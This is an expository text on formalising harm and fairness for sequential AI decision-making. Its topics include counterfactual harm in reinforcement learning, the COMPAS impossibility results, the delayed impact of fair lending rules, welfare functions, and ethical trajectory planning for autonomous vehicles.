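Doctors often treat the same patient many times, and each decision changes the patient's condition at the next. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend counterfactual harm to this setting. At each step their agent compares its action $a$ with a reference action $a'$, such as the less aggressive treatment. The "harm rate" is the probability that a patient in the current state does worse under $a$ than under $a'$, and the "harm value" is the expected size of the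 loss. The agent maximises the discounted total of

$$R = Y - \beta \times \text{harm rate},$$

where $Y$ is the outcome at that step and $\beta$ sets the weight of harm.

In one example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of the decisions. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to one quarter. At the second step, surgery improves the average outcome by a quarter of a point over medication but harms half the patients, so the agent switches to medication once $\beta$, the weight on harm, exceeds 0.5.

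A program first estimates the harm rate from records of past decisions and subtracts the penalty from each recorded outcome. A standard learning algorithm then trains on the adjusted records. Li and colleagues report that this method reduced harm in simulations while keeping outcomes relatively high. They also applied it to data on HIV treatment. The designer has to choose $\beta$, as with the drone's injury penalty.

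The estimate also needs a number that the records can't supply, the correlation $\rho$ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If both outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the average outcomes under $a$ and $a'$, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are their standard deviations, and $\Phi$ converts a standardised score into a probability. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 36 per cent if the outcomes are uncorrelated and 13 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.9. As $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1, it falls from 40 per cent to zero. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis for a plausible range of $\rho$. This is honest about the uncertainty, but when the recommended treatment changes within that range, a person still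 has to decide.

Their definition also compares outcomes only at the current step. If an operation helps today but leaves the patient weaker next month, the later loss lowers the total outcome but doesn't count as harm, because next month's comparison starts from the weakened state. An agent could therefore have a low harm rate at every step and still leave some patients worse off than if it had used the reference treatment throughout. Avoiding this would require comparing whole courses of treatment, which needs a causal model of how each patient would have changed over time.

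### Doing without the concept

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. He thought the two most serious problems were preemption and the difference between harming and failing to benefit. Beckers and colleagues quote his argument as a challenge and believe their causal account meets it.

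Their account and that of Richens and colleagues give the expected verdicts in Bradley's cases, but only after someone has chosen a default and, for the counterfactual formula, which events to hold fixed. The theft and the mercy killing have the same equations, yet people judge them differently. This supports at least part of Bradley's diagnosis, that the word "harm" covers several notions.

Other definitions try to avoid using a default. One counts an action as harmful if it causes pain, disability, death or another bad state. Richens and colleagues object that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot has surely harmed the winner, even though being left with half a jackpot isn't a bad state.

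An engineer can follow Bradley's advice fairly easily. The specification can replace a limit on "harm" with a limit on the proportion of patients who die but would have lived untreated, or on the fall in average survival compared with current practice. Both quantities have definite meanings, and nobody has to agree on which is harm.

Lawmakers have less freedom in how they treat harm, because their texts already use the word. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and people it consulted asked for a definition. Courts hearing negligence claims also need to determine whether the defendant caused significant harm. For negligent medical decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical practice as the default for comparison.

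## Fairness between groups when decisions repeat

Fairness depends on how people are treated relative to one another, whereas a harm formula compares one person's outcomes under different actions. If refusing a loan is the default, a bank that refuses everyone from one district harms nobody by the counterfactual formula, yet it treats them unfairly. Most formal definitions of fairness come from work on programs that make a single prediction about each person, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. Repeated decisions add a difficulty, because an agent's early decisions change the people it meets later.

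### Four complaints and their formulas

Let $G$ be a person's group, $a$ or $b$. $D = 1$ means the program selects the person, for a loan or a "high risk" label, and $Y = 1$ means the predicted event happens. $X$ is the information the program has about the person.

| Criterion | Requirement | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}b)$ | "My group gets fewer loans." |
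| Equal error rates | $P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}0, G)$ and $P(D{=}0 \mid Y{=}1, G)$ are the same for both groups | "I was never going to reoffend, and in the other group I would have had a better chance of a low-risk label." |
| Equal predictive value | $P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1, G)$ is the same for both groups | "The same label means something different for my group." |
| Counterfactual fairness | $P(D_{G \leftarrow a}{=}1 \mid X{=}x, G{=}a) = P(D_{G \leftarrow b}{=}1 \mid X{=}x, G{=}a)$ | "You would have said yes if I had belonged to the other group." |

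The two error rates are the false-positive rate (people flagged although the event never happens) and the miss rate. "Equal opportunity" is a weaker rule that equalises only the miss rate, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Calibration applies equal predictive value to scores, so 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group should turn out to have $Y = 1$. A calibrated score can still give unequal predictive value at a given cut-off, because one group may have more people far above it.

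Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a program's decision to match $D_{G \leftarrow b}$, the decision it would have made if the person had belonged to group $b$ and everything that group membership causes had changed accordingly. Determining this requires a causal model. Suppose employers discriminate against group $a$, which lowers its members' credit scores by 50 points, and a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 600. Ana, from group $a$, has a score of 570. The bank satisfies "fairness through unawareness" because it never looks at her group, but in group $b$ she would have scored 620 and received the loan. A counterfactually fair bank would add the 50 points back. Someone has to establish that figure first, and Ana's actual income, which the discrimination lowered, still affects whether she can repay.

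### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe answered that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be true. If a high-risk score is equally accurate for two groups that reoffend at different rates, the program's error rates must differ between them in some way.

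Take two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 will reoffend. In both groups the program misses 20 per cent of the reoffenders, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
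| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An innocent member of group 1 is four times as likely to get the label. With base rate $p$ (the share who reoffend), predictive value PPV, miss rate FNR and false-positive rate FPR, the same arithmetic gives Chouldechova's equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the reoffending rate $p$ differs, FPR must differ too. A designer can choose which of the three measures differs between the groups but can't make all three equal. To reduce group 1's FPR to 0.05 while keeping its PPV at 0.8, the program would have to miss 80 per cent of that group's reoffenders. If the designer instead sets FPR at 0.1 and FNR at 0.2 in both groups, a high-risk label is right 89 per cent of the time in group 1 and 67 per cent in group 2.

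In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had equal predictive value and equal miss rates for both groups, this difference alone would make its false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

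Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Call these averages $x$ and $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

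$$p = px + (1-p)y, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x) = y.$$

Two different base rates $p$ can satisfy this with the same $x$ and $y$ only if the program predicts perfectly, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$.

### Replies to the theorem

The theorem applies to a judge's intuition as well as to an algorithm, and it holds even if the program has the exact probability of reoffending for each combination of features. Relaxing the three conditions doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

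However, it treats the recorded outcome as the truth, and "recidivism" in the example means a future arrest. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group 1 and only 40 per cent of those in group 2. The recorded base rates are then 0.5 and 0.2, so the conflict appears in the records even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Others question whether calibration deserves equal standing. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that a score can still be calibrated after someone has manipulated it by leaving out information, and compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole districts. If half the people in a district have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and half have a 50 per cent chance, a lender can give them all a score of 0.7. The score is calibrated, since 70 per cent will repay, but with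 a cut-off of 0.8 nobody there gets a loan. This is a good reason not to rely on calibration alone, but it doesn't remove the conflict for a score that nobody has manipulated.

A different reply, made in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), is to treat a fair model and a just decision as separate aims, partly because a score often only informs a person who then decides. Chouldechova also links the harm to how the score is used. If courts give low-risk defendants one year and high-risk defendants three, false-positive rates of 0.20 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 2 mean that non-reoffenders in group 1 serve on average $2 \times 0.15 = 0.3$ years longer than those in group 2. If a high-risk label brings job training instead of prison, the same error rates favour group 1. Separating the score from its use helps a court decide which inequality matters most in its case. But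 when scores are imperfect and base rates differ, the court still has to choose between a single cut-off, which generally gives unequal error rates, and different cut-offs for the two groups, which treat people with the same score differently.

Base rates can also change. A policy that helps the worse-off group repay more often could bring the two groups' rates together, and all the criteria could then hold at once. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites a work that calls this kind of approach "escaping the impossibility of group fairness". The approach requires knowing how decisions affect people afterwards.

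### When a loan changes the borrower's score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied that question for a bank that chooses a cut-off score for each group. A borrower who repays gains 75 points in their simulation, and one who defaults loses 150. If $\rho$ is the chance of repaying, the expected change is

$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho),$$

which is positive when $\rho$ exceeds two thirds. A refused applicant's score stays the same. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.8. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is always the more cautious party in this way, and it follows that a bank maximising profit never lowers a group's average score.

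Applicants with $\rho$ between two thirds and 0.8 would gain from loans that the bank doesn't want to make. A fairness rule helps the disadvantaged group if it gets these people loans, but hurts it if it extends lending far below two thirds. An invented case shows how both can happen. Profit is measured in units of the profit on one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Expected score change | Expected profit | Share of group A | Share of group B |
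|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +52.5 | +0.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.7 | +7.5 | −0.5 | 30% | none |
| 0.5 | −37.5 | −1.5 | 50% | 10% |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to the top row only, and group A's average score rises by 10.5 points. Under a rule, the bank picks the most profitable policy that obeys it, and that depends on how large group A is:

| Group A's share of applicants | Group A's score change under demographic parity | Under equal opportunity |
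|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | −2.25 | −3.2 |
| 20% to 25% | −2.25 | +12.75 |
| 25% to 50% | +12.75 | +12.75 |
| Above 51% | +10.5 | +10.5 |

When group A is small, the bank keeps its profitable loans to group B and meets demographic parity by lending to 90 per cent of A, including many people who will default. When A is larger, the losses from those defaults are too large, so the bank lends to half of each group. A gains 2.25 points compared with having no rule, but the share of group B receiving loans falls from 90 to 50 per cent and B's average gain drops by 21 points. When A is the majority, the bank cuts lending to B to 20 per cent and A gains nothing from the rule.

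Liu and colleagues prove in general that either rule can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, and that a small enough disadvantaged group can be harmed by both if the bank lends to the other group at a high enough rate. Neither rule is always safer, and equal opportunity can even give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank with no rule would. This can happen when the group contains some people who are almost certain to repay and many who are almost certain to default. A bank with no rule already lends to almost everyone in the group who would repay, so lending to the same share of repayers in both groups may mean lending to fewer of them.

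They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with black applicants as 18 per cent of the population. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation gave similar results to each other and lowered neither group's average. When a default cost ten times the profit, no policy lowered the black group's average. The bank then needs a 91 per cent chance of repayment to break even, so more of the loans it refuses would have helped the borrower.

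If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little without fairness rules, so the rules help in more cases. Such underestimates are one reason people ask for the rules.

Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit, instead of comparing groups. In the invented case, the bank would lend to the top half of A and keep its lending to B unchanged. A gains the same 12.75 points, B loses nothing, and the bank gives up 15 units of profit for every 100 members of A. This is better than either rule in this case, as long as the bank can predict how a loan will affect a borrower's score.

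It also matters whether the credit score is the right target. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) distinguishes the ethical goal of this work, which is the long-term well-being of disadvantaged groups, from its formalisation, which uses a credit score as a proxy for financial well-being. A loan that pays for a car and a job may leave someone better off even if a late payment lowers the score. The reverse error is also possible, because in the model a refusal does no harm except that the other group may pull ahead.

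### Many rounds of lending

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model from one round to many. In *ML-fairness-gym*, an account of this work at Google Research, co-author Srinivasan (2020) describes a 100-step simulation. The bank was an agent that observed each applicant's credit score and group and chose whether to lend, and each repayment or default changed the scores it observed later. Compared with a profit-maximising lender, an equal-opportunity lender gave the poorer group significantly more loans but widened the credit gap between the groups. Srinivasan notes that the poorer group is better off when measured by loans but worse off when measured by credit scores. The simulation doesn't establish which measure to use, and the result might change if the model assigned value to loans themselves.

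Work from 2025 also gives little reason to expect much from a fairness rule alone. In the simulated lending cycles of *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fair model narrowed the gap in approvals, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved under either the fair model or the ordinary one. The paper calls this a possible "poverty trap". It also scored the models on a mix of profit and fairness. A lender that ignored group membership scored highest at every mix, with 0.80 when profit had a weight of 30 per cent and 0.97 when it had 90 per cent. If these scores are weighted averages, they fit a lender with a nearly perfect score for profit and about 0.72 for fairness. Because the result is about an average, an applicant like Ana would still have her complaint.

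Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues also simulate people leaving the applicant pool in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. Applicants in their model may stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing their peers do better. Demographic parity and equal opportunity narrowed the immediate gap between groups in who stayed but didn't guarantee fairness in the long run. An audit that covers only current applicants could miss this problem, since a lender could reach equal error rates after the people it had treated worst stopped applying.

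People also respond to decisions by changing how much effort they put into qualifying. VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* covers a NeurIPS 2020 paper in which approval can either give people a "leg-up" toward becoming qualified or reduce their motivation to qualify. A fairness constraint helps only if the leg-up effect is stronger, so the same constraint can help in one setting and do harm in another.

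Each of these simulations has its own rules for how people change. When two give different results, it is hard to tell whether they differ in how they treat fairness or in what they assume about borrowers. Creager and co-authors (2019) noticed that such papers share a structure and proposed writing all their models as causal graphs. Readers could then compare the assumptions side by side, though someone would still have to check them against real borrowers.

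### Each step, the whole run, or the record so far

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) separates static fairness from dynamic and long-term fairness. The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent has to specify the period over which the groups should be equal. Suppose the drone makes one delivery an hour, and patients in two districts, North and South, are always waiting.

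A rule for each step could require that both districts have the same chance of the next flight:

$$P(\text{North at step } t) = P(\text{South at step } t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Tossing a coin before each flight satisfies this. But after 100 flights, there is about a one in three chance that one district will have received at least ten more deliveries than the other.

A rule for the whole run compares expected totals:

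$$\left| \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^{\text{North}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^{\text{South}}\right] \right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r_t^{\text{North}}$ is the benefit to North at step $t$. This is a constraint on expected totals, like the tolerance for neglected duties, so the same planning methods can handle it. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the drone may serve North for fifty hours and then South for fifty. The totals are equal, but patients in South wait two days for the first inhaler.

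A rule about the record limits the gap at every moment:

$$|N_{\text{North}}(t) - N_{\text{South}}(t)| \le k \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $N$ counts the deliveries so far. With $k = 1$ the drone has to split each pair of flights (the first and second, the third and fourth, and so on) between the districts. The state must now include the running gap, for the same reason that the drone had to remember which neighbour's garden it had crossed. The rule is also rigid. If a patient in North has a severe attack while North is one delivery ahead, the drone flies to South first unless the designer has written an exception.

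Equality at each step doesn't guarantee equality over the whole run, even by the same measure. Srinivasan reports this for equal opportunity in the lending simulation. Suppose a bank lends to half of the creditworthy applicants in each group in the first year and to 90 per cent in the second. If group 1 has 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, 80 per cent of them get loans over the two years. If group 2 has 300 and then 100, only 60 per cent do, because most of them applied in the year when the bank approved a smaller share. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the bank caused the difference in timing, which neither percentage shows.

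Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, found relatively few attempts to define fairness for Markov decision processes. Wen and colleagues define it as a constraint on expected reward, but only for processes with separable rewards and transitions. There is more work on "bandit" problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and its choice doesn't change the situation. Some definitions of fairness for bandits forbid favouring a worse option over a better one, some require picking similar options about equally often, and some guarantee each option a minimum number of picks. These definitions can lead to different choices. For example, if North's patients always benefit slightly more, a rule of merit favours North, while a guaranteed minimum keeps some flights for South. Bandit methods are hard to extend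 to lending because a loan changes the next state.

*Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) uses logic to define fairness for agents that carry out long plans. A loan agent, for example, may check the bank's budget, rank applicants by risk and gather information before it approves anyone. Fairness through unawareness then means that the agent never learns an applicant's protected attribute, such as sex, at any point in the plan. This is stricter than deleting a column from a data set, since the agent could still learn the attribute partway through. For counterfactual fairness, Belle replaces the attribute's value in the agent's knowledge with a different one and requires that the plan still lead to the loan. If nothing else in the agent's knowledge changes, the applicant's score stays the same, so this test can miss discrimination that a causal model would reveal.

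### Failure rates and rules

Nashed and colleagues also explain why fairness researchers and researchers in ethical decision-making rarely use each other's methods, though both want systems to "do the right thing." Fairness researchers mostly came from machine learning and study programs that make predictions. They draw on anti-discrimination law and theories of distributive justice to ask whether a system's failures fall equally on different groups. Researchers in ethical decision-making came from planning and classical artificial intelligence, and they built some of their first prototypes for military use, where rules of conduct in war already existed. They ask whether an agent obeys a set of rules in every situation, as Svegliato's car obeyed its speed rules.

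A system can pass either test and fail the other. The paper gives the example of a power plant that sets prices and cuts off neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. The plant might follow all its rules and still cut off the same poor neighbourhood repeatedly, because years of neglected wiring make shortages likely there. The model's probabilities are accurate and its policy is optimal, but the neglect behind those probabilities may have differed by race. Comparing outages by neighbourhood would reveal the pattern. Conversely, a plant that cuts off hospitals equally often in rich and poor districts has equal failure rates but breaks a rule that most people would insist on.

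Planners usually don't represent race or sex, because the task doesn't need them. For this reason, Nashed and colleagues think fairness is usually not useful as a constraint on the planner. Adding such an attribute to the state changes nothing by itself unless it affects the rewards or the transitions. A fairness constraint would use the attribute, but the agent would then need information that the unawareness rule forbids. For a power plant, equal treatment of neighbourhoods may be a reasonable substitute, since the agent already knows where each neighbourhood is.

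The communities also have different evidence. A fairness researcher with a predictive model and suitable data can measure error rates on a computer. A researcher has to see a planning agent act in the world to learn whom it harms, and auditing a self-driving car requires the car and all its software. In 2023, Nashed and colleagues knew of no ethical decision-making system in real use and no rigorous empirical study of the harms that deployed planning systems cause. Public bodies and companies were already using "fair" predictive systems by then. Nashed and colleagues think that measuring people's overall welfare instead of error rates is one way to bring the two fields closer together.

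## Fair shares of benefit and risk

Measuring fairness by people's overall welfare requires a rule for ranking outcomes by the welfare of many people. A welfare function provides one by combining their utilities into a single number. It compares individuals, whereas the group criteria compare averages and error rates, and it can be used to distribute risks as well as benefits.

### Four welfare functions

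Suppose a drone serves two patients, Carol and Dan, and its operator can choose from three schedules. Schedule A gives Carol a utility of 10 and Dan 2, B gives them 6 and 5, and C gives them 5.4 each.

The utilitarian sum adds the utilities, and the Nash product multiplies them. The maximin rule looks only at the worst-off person and makes that person's utility as high as possible. The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

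$$\phi(u) = w_1 u_{(1)} + w_2 u_{(2)} + \cdots + w_n u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \cdots > w_n > 0,$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest utility and $u_{(n)}$ the highest. The last column below uses weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

| Schedule | Carol, Dan | Sum | Nash product | Maximin | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 | 4.67 |
| B | 6, 5 | 11 | **30** | 5 | 5.33 |
| C | 5.4, 5.4 | 10.8 | 29.16 | **5.4** | **5.4** |

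The Gini function can rank any of the three first, depending on the weight on the worse-off patient: A if it is below 0.57, B if it is between 0.57 and 0.6, and C if it is higher. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this flexibility as one of the function's advantages. At the extremes, equal weights give the same ranking as the sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off gives maximin.

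*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires a fair solution to have three properties. It must be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. It must treat people with identical characteristics alike, and a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one must count as an improvement. The sum lacks the third property, since moving half a point from Carol to Dan in schedule B leaves it at 11. The same transfer raises the Nash product from 30 to 30.25. Maximin can fail the first because it ranks (5, 6) and (5, 9) equally. The Gini function has all three properties. However, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) proposes four axioms for agents with several stakeholders and proves that only the Nash product satisfies them all. The choice of function therefore depends on which axioms a designer accepts.

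It also depends on what the designer knows about the utilities. Suppose Dan had reported his on a scale twice as long, so that all his numbers double, or on one that starts five points higher. Nothing about his life has changed, but the chosen schedule may:

| Function | Original numbers | Dan's doubled | Dan's raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Nash product | B | B | A |
| Maximin | C | B | A |
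| Generalised Gini (2/3, 1/3) | C | B | A |

The sum assumes that one point means the same gain for Carol as for Dan, but each scale can start anywhere. The Nash product needs no common unit, but it needs a meaningful zero for each person, such as getting no deliveries at all. Utilities must also be positive, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Maximin assumes that we can tell who is worse off. The Gini function assumes both a common unit and comparable levels, so it has the strictest data requirements.

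### Before or after the coin toss

When outcomes depend on chance, a designer can average each person's utility first and then apply the welfare function, or apply the function to each possible outcome and then average the results. The order makes no difference for the sum, but it can reverse the agent's choice under the other functions.

Suppose the drone carries one treatment, worth 10 to whichever patient gets it. The operator can toss a coin for it, give it to Carol, or split it, which wastes some and leaves each patient with 4. Here are the options under maximin:

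| Option | Average first, then take the minimum | Take the minimum first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 5 | 0 |
| Give it to Carol | 0 | 0 |
| Split it | 4 | 4 |

If we average first, we judge people's prospects, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. This view favours the coin toss, although one patient is certain to end up with nothing. If we apply the function first, we judge how people actually end up, which is the *ex post* view. This view favours splitting the treatment, but it rates a coin toss the same as favouring Carol, which most people would call unfair to Dan.

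Researchers disagree about which to use. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise expected welfare, the *ex post* version. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this cannot guarantee fairness and instead maximises the welfare of the expected returns, the *ex ante* version. The objection seems too strong. Because the Gini function is concave, expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of the expected returns, so a policy that scores well *ex post* must score at least as well *ex ante*. However, the *ex post* version does not count the value of giving Dan an equal chance.

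The difference shrinks when the same people face many coin tosses. After 100 tosses, each patient expects a total of 500, and the less lucky one gets about 460 on average. Splitting the treatment each time gives each patient only 400, so tossing the coin is now better on either view. When a single decision could kill someone, later tosses cannot make up for a bad result, so the designer has to choose between the two views.

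### Why ordinary learning fails

An agent with a single reward can work out values one step at a time. Nashed and colleagues give the standard rule:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a situation is the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the situation that action leads to. This works because past rewards are only added to the total, so they can't change which continuation is best.

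With a non-linear welfare function, the best action can depend on who has already benefited. Suppose that in each of two hours the drone can bring Carol 4 points or Dan 3, and the designer wants to maximize the Nash product of their totals. Serving each patient once gives $4 \times 3 = 12$, while serving the same one twice gives 0. The best flight in the second hour therefore depends on who was served in the first, which the state doesn't include. Scoring each hour separately doesn't help, because only one patient gains points in any hour, so the product is always 0. Training on the sum of their points doesn't help either, because the sum is largest when both flights go to Carol.

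Adding everyone's running total to the state would restore the rule, but it would greatly increase the number of states. Ten people with 20 possible totals each have about ten trillion combinations of totals. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximately maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, including when the agent can list all its states in a table. They adapted Q-learning to use the welfare function in its updates and to let the agent's choice in the same state change over time. Their algorithm provably converges, but the intractability result means it isn't guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy quickly. In their experiments, it achieved higher Nash welfare than weighted sums, mixtures of the best weighted sums, and policies that always treat a state the same way.

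The *ex ante* version is easier. If the drone tosses a coin each hour, Carol's expected total is 4 and Dan's is 3, so the product of their expected totals is 12 without any memory (the expected product is only 6). For the Gini function, a planner can use linear programming, as with moral constraints. A learning agent can estimate each person's expected total, give the largest weight to the rewards of whoever is worst off, improve its policy slightly and rank people again. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* starts from a policy trained on the ordinary sum, which generally does badly on the Gini function, and corrects it while the agent is running.

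Learning is also harder with more stakeholders. Mandal measures regret, the welfare an agent loses while it is still learning, and proves that for the Nash product the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders.

Most tests of these functions use small artificial worlds. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes simulated societies of berry harvesters that learn norms of behaviour. Societies whose agents followed maximin were fairer, had higher social welfare and developed more cooperative norms than those without it. In a second experiment, agents that combined several principles produced more fairness and sustainability than agents with only one. Woodgate gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and proposes more realistic scenarios as a next step.

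### Dividing the risks of driving

When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, its position in the lane affects how risk is divided. Moving toward the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving toward the lorry increases the risk to the car's own passengers. Mobileye's safe-distance rule determines who is responsible for a collision, but not how to share the risk that remains when everyone follows the rules. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner designed to share this remaining risk.

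At each time step, the planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user. If any trajectories stay within a "maximum acceptable risk", it discards the rest and drives the one that scores best on a combination of risk, comfort and progress toward the destination. If none do, it scores them on risk alone.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. For the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to be at each moment, as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely path. The planner then calculates the chance that the vehicles' shapes will overlap. For the harm, it first estimates how abruptly the collision would change a person's velocity:

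$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two parties, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed, which depends on their speeds and the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s.

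A second formula converts this change into a harm $H$ between 0 and 1, adjusted for the part of the vehicle that is hit:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients $c$ to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that the harm $H$ is the probability of a serious injury or worse. A road user's risk $R$ on a trajectory is the highest value of collision probability times $H$ at any moment.

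Four principles then enter the cost of a trajectory with $n$ road users:

| Principle | Cost | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum R_i$ | High average risk |
| Equality | $J_E$ = average of $\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert$ over all pairs | Differences in risk |
| Maximin | $J_M = (\max H_i)^\gamma$, with $\gamma \ge 1$ | The worst possible injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | $J_R = \sum r_i R_i$, subtracted | (A discount for risks to people who caused the danger) |

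The first three each have their own weight, and the responsibility term shares the Bayes weight. The Bayes principle is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of people. The maximin principle concerns the worst injury anyone could suffer, whereas the welfare function of the same name concerns the person with the worst prospects.

Suppose the car can pass a cyclist quickly with a wide gap, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a collision and a harm of 0.8, or slowly with a narrow gap, with a 2 per cent chance and a harm of 0.6. The cyclist's risk is 0.004 with the wide gap and 0.012 with the narrow one. Let the passengers' risk be 0.004 either way. The Bayes and equality principles favour the wide gap. The maximin principle favours the narrow gap because its harm is lower, although the cyclist's risk is three times as high. With equal weights and $\gamma = 1$, the maximin cost determines the choice,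 because the harms differ by 0.2 and the other costs by less than 0.01. With $\gamma = 40$, the maximin cost is almost zero and the car keeps the wide gap. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose one another, as they do in this example.

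The responsibility term has a different problem. Geisslinger and colleagues intend it to reduce the weight the planner gives to the risk of someone such as a pedestrian who steps out illegally, without ever favoring plans that endanger him. But the published formula divides the Bayes cost by the number of road users, $n$, but not the responsibility discount. With ten road users and a responsibility of $r = 0.3$, the pedestrian's risk has a weight of $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, so these two terms together favor plans that increase it. Dividing the discount by $n$ as well would fix this.

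### Who was hurt in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the experiment left out the responsibility principle.

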